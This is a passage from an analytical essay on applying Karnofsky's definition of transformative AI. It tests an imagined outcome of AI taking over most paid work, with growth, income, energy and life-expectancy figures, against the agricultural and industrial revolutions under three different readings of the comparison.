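If no single scale can measure both revolutions, people can still apply Karnofsky's definition in three ways. They can take the "or" in "agricultural or industrial revolution" literally and require AI's effects to match whichever revolution was smaller. They can require a match on several measures at once. Or they can treat the two revolutions as examples of a very rare kind of event, without measuring anything precisely.

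An imagined outcome shows how much the choice matters. AI takes over most paid work between 2030 and 2050. World output grows by 10 percent a year, about three times today's rate, and ends up 6.7 times as large. Population rises by 8 percent, so income per person rises to 6.2 times its starting level. Energy use per person doubles, and people live ten years longer.

| Measure | Imagined outcome | Matches farming? | Matches industry? |
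|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 3 times the earlier rate | No | No |
| Population | 1.08-fold | No | No |
| Energy per person | 2-fold | No | No |
| Income per person | 6.2-fold | Yes | No |
| Life expectancy | Up 10 years | Yes | No |
| Way of life | Most adults have no job | Yes | Yes |

Under the lower bar, the outcome passes on income, life expectancy and way of life, and fails on the rest. If matching on any one measure is enough, it passes, but so would almost any outcome. Farming raised income per person only about 1.5-fold, and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year does that in about 20 years without AI. The lower bar is therefore useful only after people have agreed on a measure. It is hard to meet for growth, where AI would have to speed up the economy 65-fold, and very easy to meet for income and life expectancy.

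Requiring several matches prevents such easy passes. The imagined outcome matches farming on three of the six measures and industry on one. It fails if AI has to match the same revolution on at least four measures and passes if three are enough, and the definition gives no reason to choose four over three.

By a strict count, the industrial revolution itself would not match farming on four of the six measures, because it falls short on growth, population and, narrowly, energy. The measures also overlap. Richer people usually use more energy, so counting both income and energy partly counts the same change twice. And no plausible AI would multiply the human population eightfold this century, which all but rules out a match on population.

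If the comparison is read as being about rare and enormous changes, the imagined outcome easily qualifies, because most adults would have stopped working for a living, which has never happened before. This reading is the closest to Karnofsky's own explanations, which leave a good deal to judgment. The Second Thoughts essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses Silver's scale similarly. It puts the most advanced AI at level 10, above agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and the only earlier event it places at that level is the rise of humans to dominance.

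The loose reading is good enough for a government or a charity deciding whether AI deserves serious preparation. It is much worse for forecasting, because two members of the expert panel could both give a 35 percent chance of level 9 or above while one imagines mass unemployment and the other something like the printing press. They could then watch the same events and disagree about who was right.

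People can check a forecast only if it includes a measure, a number and a date. Davidson's threshold of 30 percent growth has the first two and needs only a year. But a precise test can exclude changes that almost everyone would call transformative. In the imagined outcome, most of the world's adults have lost their jobs, yet growth reaches only a third of Davidson's threshold.
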